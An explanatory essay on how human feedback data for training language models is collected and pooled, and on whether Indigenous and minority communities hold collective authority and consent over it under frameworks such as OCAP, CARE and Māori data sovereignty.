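# Community authority and consent in collecting human feedback data for AI alignment

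## How human feedback is collected and used in training

Human feedback data consists of people's judgments about how an AI model behaves, such as rankings of its answers, ratings, written principles and explanations. Developers use this data to train and test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most of it comes from annotators, who are paid for their judgments and agree to the work as individuals. Indigenous peoples, speakers of minority languages and other groups with their own institutions increasingly claim a collective say over how companies and researchers collect and use such data. Community authority is a community's standing to permit, set conditions on or refuse the collection and use of data from or about it. Collective consent is agreement that a community gives through its own decision process, in addition to the consent of its members.

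Whether a community could exercise authority over feedback data, or give or refuse consent to its use, depends a good deal on where human judgments enter the training process, who handles them, and what remains of them in the finished model.

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, which makes it fluent but not very useful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with two models' continuations of "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, which had completed only this first stage, gave the right name followed by stray facts about executive orders and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through further training, gave the name and the dates in office and stopped. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the part of that further training that uses people's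 comparisons of model outputs.

### From prompt to preference

OpenAI published the standard method in 2022 with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how the company began by collecting prompts, the requests to which the model responds. Contractors wrote the first batch. Most of the rest came from customers using the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models, where the company repeatedly notified them that it might train on what they typed. More than 96% of the dataset was in English. The contractors also wrote example answers, and OpenAI tuned its GPT-3 model to imitate them.

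The tuned model then produced several answers to each prompt, and a contractor ranked between four and nine of them from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Each pair, labelled with the preferred answer, is one item of preference data. Anthropic used a simpler format, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Workers held live conversations with a model that offered two replies at every turn, and the conversation continued from the reply they thought was better. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply.

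Each comparison is recorded as a preferred response and a rejected one, whatever standard the worker used to judge them. That standard depends on the instructions. OpenAI told its contractors to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness when evaluating the finished models. Anthropic largely let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

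Developers then pool the judgments. When several people have judged the same pair, a developer may take the majority's choice or keep the share of votes on each side. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, treats pooling as a separate step and observes that technical reports often don't give reasons for such design choices. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most of the comparisons for InstructGPT, so most had no votes to combine. The pooling happened implicitly, when thousands of single judgments from different people went into one training set.

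The people who provide feedback often disagree. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own workers only about 63% of the time, on a two-way choice where guessing would produce 50%. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs with four judgments each, and found that annotators split over the better answer on about 39% of pairs, even after leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the typical annotator in two widely used datasets is also routinely inconsistent on similar prompts. Some of this variation is noise and some is probably a real difference in values, but researchers cannot tell which from a dataset with one judgment per pair.

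### The reward model

No developer can ask a person about every answer a model might give. It therefore trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what the annotators would choose. The usual basis is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

P is the probability that an annotator picks answer A over answer B to the same prompt. The reward model assigns the two answers numerical scores, r(A) and r(B). The sigmoid function, sigmoid(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d), where e is about 2.718, turns the difference d = r(A) − r(B) into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and P approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's. P depends only on the difference, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it.

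Suppose a user asks how to speak to a bereaved family, and the reward model scores answer A at 1.5 and answer B at 0.5. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the predicted probability that the annotator will pick A is 73%. The annotator picks B. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the actual choice, which is −ln(0.27), or about 1.31. If the annotator had picked A, the error would have been only 0.31. Training then adjusts the reward model so that B scores higher and A lower. Because the same internal settings produce every score, the adjustment also changes the scores of similar answers to prompts the annotator never saw.

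If ten people judge the pair and seven prefer A while three prefer B, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap is the same whether the three who prefer B are scattered individuals or the only members of one community in the pool. The formula has no term for who is choosing, so a minority's judgments can be lost in the total.

In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting version. People take no direct part in this step. OpenAI ran it on 31,000 prompts without human labels, using the reward model's scores in place of the contractors' judgments.

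OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained on human feedback, to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size. It is less clear whether other people would share this preference. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the groups they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6%. The drop was small, but all five groups had come through the same hiring process. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model's predicted preference rates closely matched crowdworkers' actual choices on helpfulness data. They concluded that users would prefer the trained model at a predictable rate if the crowdworkers represented those users well. That condition is not met for a community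 with no members among the crowdworkers.

### Other routes for human judgment

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does away with the separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation, which starts from the fact that the best possible model for a given reward, under the usual penalty for drifting, has an exact form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

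Here x is the prompt and y an answer. π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives that answer, π*(y|x) the probability that the best model gives it, r(x,y) the answer's score, β the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives r = β·log(π*/π_ref) + β·log Z(x). Two answers to the same prompt share the same Z(x), so it cancels when their scores go into the Bradley-Terry formula. An answer's score then in effect measures how much more probable training has made it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) used this to train language models on comparisons with an ordinary classification loss, and matched or beat existing RLHF methods. The annotators' task is the same, but their choices train the language model directly, without a separate reward model.

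To train a model with a constitution, the developer writes down principles, prompts a model to answer in line with them, and pairs those answers with unfiltered ones, marking the first kind as preferred. This is one form of AI-generated feedback, in which a model supplies the training signal that annotators once supplied. Human judgment still enters through the few people who write the constitution. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) audits public documents on six model families from five companies and notes that Anthropic's constitution for Claude borrows from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and encourages attention to non-Western perspectives. Chalkidis concludes that the development teams most likely chose the objectives for all six families, and that half the cases contain no explicit statement about who chose them.

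Ordinary users also supply judgments. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and screens that show two answers side by side. Some applications use the clicks for training, which makes users unpaid annotators who have no instructions and may not know they have this role. Others use the clicks only to compare models.

According to Lambert, nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models, so how much human feedback still matters in 2026 is partly guesswork. RLHF was the main method in early 2023. It is now used alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model from example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer, such as a mathematical one, is right. Meta wrote that most of Llama 3's training data came from models. Yet Lambert still counts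 preference training among the stages that developers cannot easily drop, and professional workforces still produce datasets for the most popular models. Human comparisons matter most where no program can check the answer, as with tone, offence and what is fit to say about a sacred subject, and communities are likely to differ on these questions.

### Developer, vendor, annotator

Developers typically obtain human feedback from individual annotators through a vendor or platform. The developer signs a contract and agrees on detailed instructions with the vendor, which finds and manages the workers. According to Lambert, data then arrives in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks, and one of the smaller contracts costs $500,000. Some developers instead hire through open marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays by the task, or Upwork, where hourly pay is easy to arrange.

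Annotators make the individual choices, but *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that project managers and clients often choose which values to prioritise. Community bodies have no role in this process. Each annotator deals with the vendor or platform alone, and sometimes has to keep the work secret. Anthropic's 2022 instructions for provoking harmful replies, for example, told workers that the project was confidential and that they should not share any details. An annotator who followed these instructions could not have consulted an elder or a council about a doubtful case.

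Some companies have collected feedback from very small groups of people. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT and deliberately kept the team small to make close communication easier. Anthropic's early public dataset holds roughly 160,000 comparisons. When the company reviewed its workforce, it found that about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data, and it then relied on a "select" group of around 30. Of these, 28 answered a demographic survey. Nineteen were white and one was Black; none was American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. Nineteen of OpenAI's contractors answered a similar survey, and none of them identified as Indigenous either.

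These figures are from 2022, and later pools may be far larger and more varied. Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023 but did not say how many people made them or who they were. Chalkidis found that such omissions are now normal and that nearly everything public about annotators comes from the first papers. For Claude 3 and 4, Anthropic says only that it works with several "data work platforms" that engage and manage the workers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether annotation is still as concentrated as it was in 2022.

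### Outside the dominant developer populations

Dominant developer populations are the people who build the leading models and set their objectives, and the wider publics who share their languages and norms. In practice, these are staff at a few American and Chinese companies and the mostly urban, educated, English- or Chinese-speaking societies around them. A group is outside these populations when it has little part in deciding what counts as a good answer, even if the answers concern it.

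Indigenous peoples, such as Māori in New Zealand, First Nations in Canada and the Sámi of northern Europe, are outside in this sense. So are speakers of minority languages such as Welsh or Basque, Deaf communities that use sign languages, religious minorities, Dalits and other groups ranked low in a caste system, disabled people, ethnic minorities within the developers' own countries, and much of the population of Africa, South Asia and Latin America. Some of these groups have governments, language boards or membership organisations that can negotiate and sign agreements. Others are closer to demographic categories, and nobody is entitled to answer for them. Collective consent from these groups would first require creating a body that could give it.

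A community does not become part of a model's target group by supplying annotation labour. Among the contractors who answered OpenAI's survey, 22% were Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi, compared with 17% who were American, but they worked from instructions that OpenAI's researchers had written. In *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Peter and Devlin (2025) draw on studies of annotation work to argue that annotators tend to put what they take to be the client's norms ahead of their own views, so hiring a more diverse workforce may change the data less than hoped. They also describe the risk that finished models will demean or stereotype communities outside the target group, or leave them out of accounts of history.

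Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledged that no system can match everyone's preferences at once, and they did not claim that their contractors were the right source of preferences. For text that disproportionately affects a minority, they suggested giving more weight to annotators who belong to it. This might well improve the answers, but the developer would still choose which texts qualify, who counts as a member and how much extra weight to give, and the people concerned would have no standing to refuse. The method therefore leaves open the political question of who may decide how a community's judgments are gathered and used.

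## What community data governance requires

Indigenous organisations have worked on this question since at least the 1990s, mostly in disputes over health surveys, official statistics and genetic research. Their claim, which they call Indigenous data sovereignty, is that Indigenous peoples should govern data from or about them under their own laws and institutions. Its main statements are OCAP in Canada, the Māori data sovereignty principles in New Zealand and the international CARE principles. All three are older than ChatGPT, so applying them to human feedback data takes some interpretation.

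### The UN Declaration

The Māori and CARE principles are explicitly based on the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. OCAP is older, but First Nations now cite the Declaration in support of it. Articles 3 and 4 concern self-determination and self-government. Under Article 18, Indigenous peoples have the right to take part in decisions that would affect their rights, through representatives they choose by their own procedures. Under Article 31, they have the right to maintain, control, protect and develop their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including oral traditions and literatures.

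None of these articles mentions data, so others have had to argue for the connection. Kukutai, Campbell-Kamariera and colleagues (2023), in *Māori Data Governance Model*, hold that self-government means little to a people without control over the data about it. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) starts from heritage instead, and counts information embedded in a people's languages, knowledge and practices as Indigenous data.

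The Declaration addresses states and is not a binding treaty, so a company that buys annotations has no direct duty under it. Kukutai and colleagues note that the UN Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy has called on governments and private corporations to uphold Indigenous data sovereignty, but nobody can enforce that call.

### OCAP

OCAP stands for ownership, control, access and possession. The First Nations Information Governance Centre (2014), in *Ownership, Control, Access and Possession (OCAP™)*, traces it to a 1998 brainstorming session of the committee behind a First Nations and Inuit health survey. The first version was OCA, a reference to the Oka Crisis of 1990, an armed standoff over Mohawk land in Quebec. The committee added possession soon after.

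By then, First Nations had complained that governments gathered far more data than their programmes needed. They also objected that researchers arrived with finished, funded designs, asked only for approval, and returned results in an inaccessible form or not at all. Between 1982 and 1985, Richard Ward, a researcher at the University of British Columbia, took 883 vials of blood from Nuu-chah-nulth people for a study of arthritis. He later took the samples to Utah and then Oxford, and used them to publish more than 200 papers on unrelated subjects, including HIV/AIDS and migration across the Bering Strait. Data from a diabetes study of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona were also reused for unrelated research.

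Another of the centre's cases is closer to AI training. In 2001 Health Canada, the federal health department, began giving First Nations pharmacy claims to Brogan Inc., a consulting firm that offered the data for sale to drug companies. The department removed details that identified individuals but kept those that identified communities. It did not tell the Assembly of First Nations, the national organisation of chiefs, until 2007, after it had agreed to extend Brogan's access for five years. Officials reasoned that no privacy interest remained without the personal identifiers, and they had not considered that First Nations might have an interest of their own. A developer that strips annotators' names from preference data but keeps a field for ethnicity or language would be doing much the same thing.

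Under the ownership principle, a community owns its information collectively, as a person owns personal information. Another institution may look after the data if it answers to the community. Control covers the data from collection to destruction. For human feedback, this would include a say over the prompts and rating instructions, which developers now write. Access means that First Nations must be able to get data about themselves wherever it is, and that they decide who else may see their collective information. Possession is physical control of the data. The centre describes it as the mechanism that protects ownership and control, because First Nations generally have little power over data that somebody else holds.

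The centre also says that all four principles must be followed. A developer that only sent a community a copy of its members' rankings would meet half of the access principle and none of the other three. Approval by an outside ethics board would not be enough either. The centre regards such boards as a form of self-regulation by governments and universities, and holds that only a First Nation can judge what is in its own interest. The same objection would apply to an AI company's internal review.

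### CARE and FAIR

CARE came out of a dispute about openness. In 2016 a group of scientists published the FAIR principles, under which research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (able to work with other data and software) and reusable. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance objected that FAIR concerns the characteristics of data and ignores power differences and the history of how people obtained the data. Much Indigenous material reached archives without proper consent. UBC's *AI Reflections* (2025) describes how institutions published and then digitised such material, so that anything in open access is now likely to end up in generative AI training data.

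The alliance's answer has four parts:

- **Collective benefit.** Communities should share equitably in any value that others create from their data, and institutions should help them use it for their own ends. Paying annotators by the task doesn't achieve this, because the money goes to individuals.
- **Authority to control.** Indigenous peoples have collective as well as individual rights to free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), which means consent without coercion, before the activity starts and on full information. They also write the protocols for their data.
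- **Responsibility.** Whoever works with the data must show openly how its use has benefited the people concerned, help to build an Indigenous data workforce, and provide resources for data grounded in Indigenous languages and worldviews.
- **Ethics.** The people concerned assess the harms and benefits from their own perspective. Metadata, the descriptive record that accompanies a dataset, should state where the data came from, why someone collected it and what limits apply to secondary use, meaning use for another purpose.

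FAIR and CARE are compatible up to a point, and good metadata supports both. FAIR data need not be open to everyone, since a repository can publish a description of a dataset and still require permission to see the contents.

FAIR and CARE conflict over reuse. Under FAIR, a set of 5,000 rankings by speakers of a small language would ideally have a common format and a clear licence, and be easy to reuse, even for purposes that nobody foresaw. Under CARE, the community decides whether to allow an unforeseen purpose, and may refuse. The common format also makes it easy to merge the rankings with dozens of other datasets, and the community's conditions can easily get lost when that happens. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) recommends leading with CARE and applying it to data that institutions already hold as well as to new projects. For AI developers, that would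 include preference datasets already in circulation.

### Māori data sovereignty

Māori base their claim on the UN Declaration and on Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 treaty between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. Much of the history behind the claim concerns official statistics. According to Kukutai and colleagues, Māori are more likely than other groups to deal with government agencies and so appear in more government datasets. Yet Māori organisations can seldom use the data to answer their own questions, and analysts have often used it to describe Māori in terms of what they lack.

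*Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018), by the Māori data sovereignty network Te Mana Raraunga, has six headings, five of which are summarized here. Rangatiratanga (authority) covers control of data from its creation to its reuse, with storage in New Zealand whenever possible. Whakapapa (genealogy) covers records of where data came from, why it was collected and who was involved. Kotahitanga (collective benefit) includes training a Māori data workforce. Manaakitanga (reciprocity) includes free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) for all data from or about Māori. Less defined consent calls for stronger governance, and consent is arguably less defined when an annotator accepts a platform's general terms. Under kaitiakitanga (guardianship), Māori decide which data is tapu (restricted) and which is noa (open).

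The remaining heading, whanaungatanga (obligations), affects annotation most directly. It requires balancing individuals' rights against those of the groups they belong to, and in some contexts the collective rights prevail. A Māori annotator's personal consent would therefore not always be enough.

The Māori Data Governance Model of 2023 turns these ideas into guidance for New Zealand's public service. It resulted from an agreement between the national statistics office and the Data Iwi Leaders Group, which represents iwi (tribes). Its eight pou, or pillars, are workforce capacity, infrastructure, collection, protection, access and repatriation, use and reuse, quality, and classification. According to the New Zealand Government's *Māori data* guidance, an agency should consult its Māori advisers early and consider recording the data's origin, purpose and context before it signs a sharing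 agreement. The model does not cover private companies, although Kukutai and colleagues observe that Māori data increasingly sits in systems that the private sector designs and controls.

Tikanga in Technology's *Principles of Māori Algorithmic Sovereignty* (2023) asserts a Māori right to control an algorithm's design, the choice of its inputs, the interpretation of its outputs and its deployment. Applied to RLHF, this would give Māori a say over the reward model as well as the rankings used to train it. This matters because a developer could return every ranking to a community and still keep a model that predicts what its members would choose.

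### Is a ranking Indigenous data?

Whether these requirements apply to preference data depends on what counts as Indigenous data. Definitions vary, and they were written with surveys, archives and blood samples in mind.

Suppose an annotator belongs to a people whose mourning ceremony includes a chant that only certain families may recite. The annotator is comparing two chatbot answers to a user who asked how a guest should behave at the ceremony. Answer A explains when to stand and when to keep silent, and suggests asking the hosts about anything else. Answer B adds the words of the chant. The annotator picks A. The annotator later compares two emails asking a landlord to fix a boiler, and picks the shorter one. The dataset records both choices in the same form.

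OCAP covers information about First Nations and their cultural knowledge, and the alliance's definition of Indigenous data is similar. Under either, there is a good case for including the ceremony ranking and almost none for including the ranking of boiler emails. The Māori definitions are wider. Te Mana Raraunga's principles cover information "about or from" Māori people, and its charter covers data that Māori produce. Read literally, both include the email ranking. Taiuru, a writer on Māori data, also includes data that may affect Māori, which could include rankings by people with no Māori connection.

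The case for including the ceremony ranking is that the annotator was applying a community rule, and knowledge of that rule made the judgment worth buying. A single ranking reveals little, but a reward model trained on several hundred could learn to give low scores to answers that disclose restricted words. It would then contain a rough working copy of the community's protocol. Similarly, a fluent speaker's choices between sentences show what sounds right in that language. The record can also expose the chant that the rule protects, because the rejected answer contains it. If the annotator adds a note that the words are accurate but private, the developer also has confirmation that the copy is authentic.

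One argument against treating an annotator's rankings as community data is that the annotator wrote neither answer and gave an opinion about a machine's text. That opinion may be mistaken, or may differ from what the elders think. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that annotators are often inconsistent on similar prompts, so one choice is poor evidence of anybody's norms. If everything a Māori worker produces is Māori data, then so are the spreadsheets a Māori accountant prepares for a shipping firm. Such a broad definition would also burden community members, because developers would have to ask all their annotators about their ancestry to find out which rankings needed permission, and some would probably avoid hiring the people concerned.

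These objections are convincing for the boiler emails but much less so for the ceremony. It hardly matters who wrote the two answers if choosing between them takes the community's knowledge. A sensible test is therefore that a ranking falls under community authority if the annotator had to draw on the community's language, protocol or restricted knowledge to make it. The annotator's ancestry alone would not be enough. Written explanations and principles will meet this test more often than bare rankings because they state the rule explicitly.

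Labelling can also turn a dataset into data about a community. If a developer tags 10,000 email rankings as the work of Māori annotators and uses them to train a model to write the way Māori prefer, the collection becomes data about Māori, even though no single ranking is. Similarly, each claim in the Brogan data concerned one patient's medicine, but the community identifiers made the whole set informative about communities.

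Some cases will remain unclear, such as an email that addresses an elder according to custom. Under all three sets of principles, the community would decide these cases, so a developer could not sort the items alone and ask permission only for those it considered sensitive.

### The principles applied to AI, 2025–2026

In October 2025 Te Kāhui Raraunga, the working arm of the Data Iwi Leaders Group, published a framework for AI that adds to the 2023 model. RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025) lists its safeguards, including regular checks for bias, clear accountability and the ability to leave or change a system if prejudice emerges. The group also wants an independent monitoring body and a public register of the algorithms that agencies use. Its lead technician, Kirikowhai Mikaere, said people had provided data without really giving permission for its use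 in AI. In August 2026 New Zealand's Human Rights Commission called for Māori data sovereignty to be central to how the country develops and governs AI, according to 1News' *HRC calls for human rights-centred, Te Tiriti-based approach to AI* (2026).

In December 2025, chiefs meeting in Ottawa adopted by consensus the Assembly of First Nations' resolution *Support for a First Nations Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It provides for a national First Nations strategy on AI and data by December 2026. The chiefs also want to propose their own policy to the federal government, with strict regulations in line with OCAP, transparency about how developers create and operate AI, and compensation for the use of First Nations data.

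*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which the federal government published in June 2026, describes data as a "strategic national asset" and aims to open public-sector data to innovators, beginning with health. It promises strong privacy protections, but Health Canada also thought it had dealt with privacy in the Brogan case. In a short section on Indigenous leadership, the government commits to supporting Indigenous self-determination over how AI is built and used in Indigenous contexts. The only action listed there is support for Indigenous-led language and culture projects, and the strategy does not mention OCAP.

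OpenCanada's critical essay *Canada Wants Sovereign AI. But Sovereign for Whom?* argues that permission to use a recording for language revival or an interview for a health study is not permission to train a model on it. The essay says a Nation's authority includes deciding that some information should never enter an AI system. It also distinguishes representation from authority, because a model could become very good at producing Indigenous content while the peoples concerned had little say over the data behind it. This concern also applies to human feedback, since developers might recruit Indigenous annotators specifically to improve such content.

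An opinion article in the UN Chronicle, a United Nations magazine, made five demands for AI policy in September 2026. It calls on governments and companies to treat Indigenous data sovereignty as a legal and ethical requirement, to follow Indigenous-led protocols when they break data down by group, and to give Indigenous people seats on the bodies that set standards and audit systems. It also calls on AI developers to accept that some knowledge should stay undigitised. The demand closest to human feedback is to extend free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) to the evaluation and revision of AI systems, since developers use people's judgments at both stages. The article does not commit the UN.

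### Communities without recognised self-government

OCAP belongs to First Nations. It doesn't cover Inuit or Métis, who have their own approaches. An article in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, argues that Métis must help write the rules if AI is to serve them. *Understanding OCAP®*, from the First Nations Information Governance Centre, explains that each First Nation applies OCAP according to its own worldview and protocols. A developer therefore cannot apply OCAP unchanged to Welsh speakers or Deaf signers.

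CARE is easier to apply across different communities. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance regards it as a minimum standard for Indigenous data, with local rules taking precedence where they exist. Indigenous communities without such rules can use CARE to work out what they expect from outsiders. The alliance also notes interest in using it for other groups, and cites work on genetic research with Roma people in Europe and on data about communities in wartime. The UK Data Service's *CARE data principles* presents CARE as a guide for data about marginalised communities as well as Indigenous ones.

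A developer could carry out much of CARE for any group, including one without a government. It could record where rankings came from and what the annotators agreed to, report how it used the rankings, pay for work in the group's language, and share the benefits. Authority to control is harder to transfer because some person or body has to exercise it. A Deaf association or a Dalit organisation could negotiate for control in a contract, but it could not appeal to the Declaration unless its members were also Indigenous. A developer that disliked its terms could still recruit its members individually through a crowdsourcing platform.

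## Who has the authority to decide

A developer that recruits a community's members one by one still has to decide what to do when their judgments differ from its own. Coyne sets out three models of the annotator's role, and each leads to a different response. In the extension model, annotators apply the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge themselves. In the evidence model, annotators help the designers learn either a fact, such as the safe dose of a medicine, or the views of some population. In the authority model, annotators' judgments give the designers a reason to act because of who the annotators are, even if the designers remain unconvinced.

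The annotator rejected an answer because it gave away the words of the restricted mourning chant, but the designers might have preferred that answer. Under the extension model, the annotator has then made a mistake, and the designers should overrule the rejection. Under the evidence model, the designers have learned that disclosure may offend people, and they weigh this against whatever else they know. Under the authority model, the designers must leave the chant out even if they would prefer to include it.

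### What each model requires

The models require different ways of recruiting annotators, wording the task, checking the work and pooling the results. Coyne splits the evidence model in two because finding out a fact requires different methods from finding out what people think.

| Model | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the work | How to pool it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare it with the designers' own labels or with other annotators' | Usually a single verdict |
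| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Measure agreement among annotators | Usually a single verdict |
| Evidence about a population's views | A representative pool, or people who know the population well | Would most people find this offensive? | Avoid both checks | Keep the share of votes on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Avoid both checks | Depends on what is fair |

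Agreement among annotators is a good sign when a question has one right answer, but it is a poor test of a group meant to reflect a divided population or settle a dispute, since we don't expect the members of a parliament to all vote the same way.

The models also differ over minorities. If 70% of annotators accept an answer and 30% object, a developer following the extension model can treat the 30% as noise. If the aim is to learn what a population thinks, the split is the finding. In the authority model, the developer has to ask whether the 70% has the right to decide for the rest. Coyne takes majority rule as a starting point, partly because people who lose one vote may win others. That reason does not apply to a small community that is outnumbered on every question about its own ceremonies.

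### Early practice at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's hiring of labellers for InstructGPT in 2022 is a clear early case of extension. Ouyang and colleagues labelled prompts and answers for sensitive content and ranked model answers, then measured how often job candidates agreed with them on each task. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored out of 7. The researchers aimed for at least 75% agreement on both tasks and a score of 6 for the replies, but treated these cutoffs as flexible. After hiring, they wrote the instructions and answered questions about doubtful cases in a shared chat room. They said they were aligning the model to their own preferences and, by proxy, to OpenAI's.

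Such a test can exclude people for following their community's norms. If six of 20 comparisons depend on a community norm that the researchers don't share, a candidate who follows that norm on those six and agrees with the researchers on the other 14 scores 70%, which is below the cutoff.

A fourth test had a different purpose. OpenAI said it could not legally hire on demographic criteria, so it asked candidates to name the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. Coyne regards this as an isolated use of the evidence model in a pipeline built for extension. A candidate who named First Nations did not necessarily belong to one, and no First Nation helped assess the answer.

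OpenAI also hired a comparison group without screening. Its members agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened contractors. Screening therefore doesn't seem to have made the team more uniform overall, but these averages cannot show its effect on questions where a particular community would have differed.

Anthropic chose its early annotators by spot-checking their writing. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the model would also be good judges of its replies. They did not filter workers by agreement, which they later found was low. They hoped that data from a varied crowd would be about as good as a smaller dataset with more checking. Coyne classifies this approach as the evidence model.

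Anthropic still chose the annotators, mainly inviting workers in the United States who held Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification. It had tried the platform's international workers but judged their data considerably worse, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study. Anthropic's annotators had more freedom than OpenAI's to define "harmful", but they could not require the company to follow their definition.

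Screening for agreement continued after InstructGPT. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, lists two standard criteria, agreement with other annotators and agreement with experts, and says developers use the second to keep only workers who closely match the experts. Seventy full-time workers labelled the safety dataset *BeaverTails* (2023). Reviewers checked their work against the research team's standards, and a batch needed 90% agreement to pass. The researchers and workers at first disagreed about how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control and marijuana legalisation, but agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months. The researchers blamed the early disputes on their own overly simple criteria, and clearer ones probably explain part of the rise. Workers may also have learned which answers the researchers wanted, which may explain some of the rest.

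### Why authority and extension conflict

Some of the models can be combined. Coyne compares a mixture of evidence and authority to a jury, whose verdict people accept partly because it is likely to be right and partly because of how its members were chosen. Extension and evidence are compatible if the designers want to follow a community's standards.

The difference between authority and extension matters only when annotators and designers disagree. Annotators prevail if they have authority, while designers prevail under extension, so the two cannot be combined. A developer that keeps the power to remove or correct annotators who disagree with it is therefore practising extension, whatever it calls the process.

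Coyne argues that annotators can have real authority even though the developer sets the task and pays for the work, since governments also create independent agencies that sometimes supervise the government itself. The comparison is fair, but it applies only if the developer doesn't interfere with the annotators' decisions.

A developer that practises extension but claims its annotators had authority shifts responsibility away from itself. Suppose a company announces that Māori advisers decided how its chatbot treats sacred subjects, when in fact it hired only candidates whose labels matched its own and corrected them when they strayed. If the chatbot then recites restricted words to a tourist, the company can say that it deferred to the community, and the blame falls on advisers who had no power to prevent the disclosure. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering". InstructGPT is not an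 example, since Ouyang and colleagues said plainly whose preferences they were using.

The risk is greatest for projects that advertise inclusion. Peter and Devlin reviewed several recent efforts to build more inclusive alignment datasets and found that all were consultative, meaning that people contributed views but could not decide how the finished model was configured.

Coyne points out that genuine authority also spreads responsibility, and that there are good reasons to keep developers answerable for the harm their systems do. A community that took charge of a chatbot's behaviour might share the blame for a system it did not build. It might reasonably prefer the narrower power to refuse or set conditions on the use of its data.

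### Grounds for community authority

Coyne finds it implausible that a lone annotator has authority just by being an annotator. A community might claim authority on four grounds: self-determination, protection from harm to the group, joint authorship of norms, and better knowledge of its own situation. These grounds support different powers, and none gives the community authority over every ranking a member produces.

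Self-determination is central to Indigenous data sovereignty. Sapignoli and Hudson (2026), in *Indigenous-led futures in Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the term adapts an idea from cloud computing, where "data sovereignty" means that data falls under the law of the country that stores it. Indigenous scholars instead place data under the law of the nation where it originated. A community that bases its claim to authority on self-determination needn't prove that it would suffer harm or that it knows more than the developer.

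Self-determination supports a nation's control over preference rankings more strongly than its control over the chatbot trained on them. A nation can refuse to let a company collect judgments about its ceremonies, much as it can close an archive. But the chatbot also answers historians, former members and critics of the nation's leaders, who have their own interests in what it tells them. Coyne's authority model is about what a system may output, so it only partly overlaps with data sovereignty claims.

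Group harm matters because one member's disclosure can affect others who never agreed to it. If 300 members supply enough rankings for a reward model to learn a restricted protocol, another member can't keep the protocol out of the model by refusing to take part. Only a decision that binds the whole group could have prevented the model from learning it.

Yet a regulator or court could also protect the group, so the risk of harm does not show that the community itself must decide. That risk may also justify giving authority to a different set of people. Zhang and Lu argue in *Beyond Preference Aggregation* that those who bear disproportionate risks from AI should have a real part in shaping and contesting it. Their examples include content moderators, people whom automated systems misclassify, and marginalised language communities. Refusing to provide data can also cause harm, because a model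 that learns nothing from a community may continue to stereotype it.

The argument from joint authorship is that many people create a community's norms over generations, so no single member can sell them. *The Cultures That Calibrate AI*, a short opinion essay by Gattupalli, compares Indigenous knowledge to a governing document, with rules for who may interpret it, how the community validates an interpretation, and when anyone may act on it. A developer that buys a member's judgment but ignores those rules has taken only part of the knowledge. Sapignoli and Hudson quote the computer scientist Te Taka Keegan, who similarly argues that when technologies learn and distribute Indigenous languages without Indigenous oversight, they displace the authority of the people who protected those languages.

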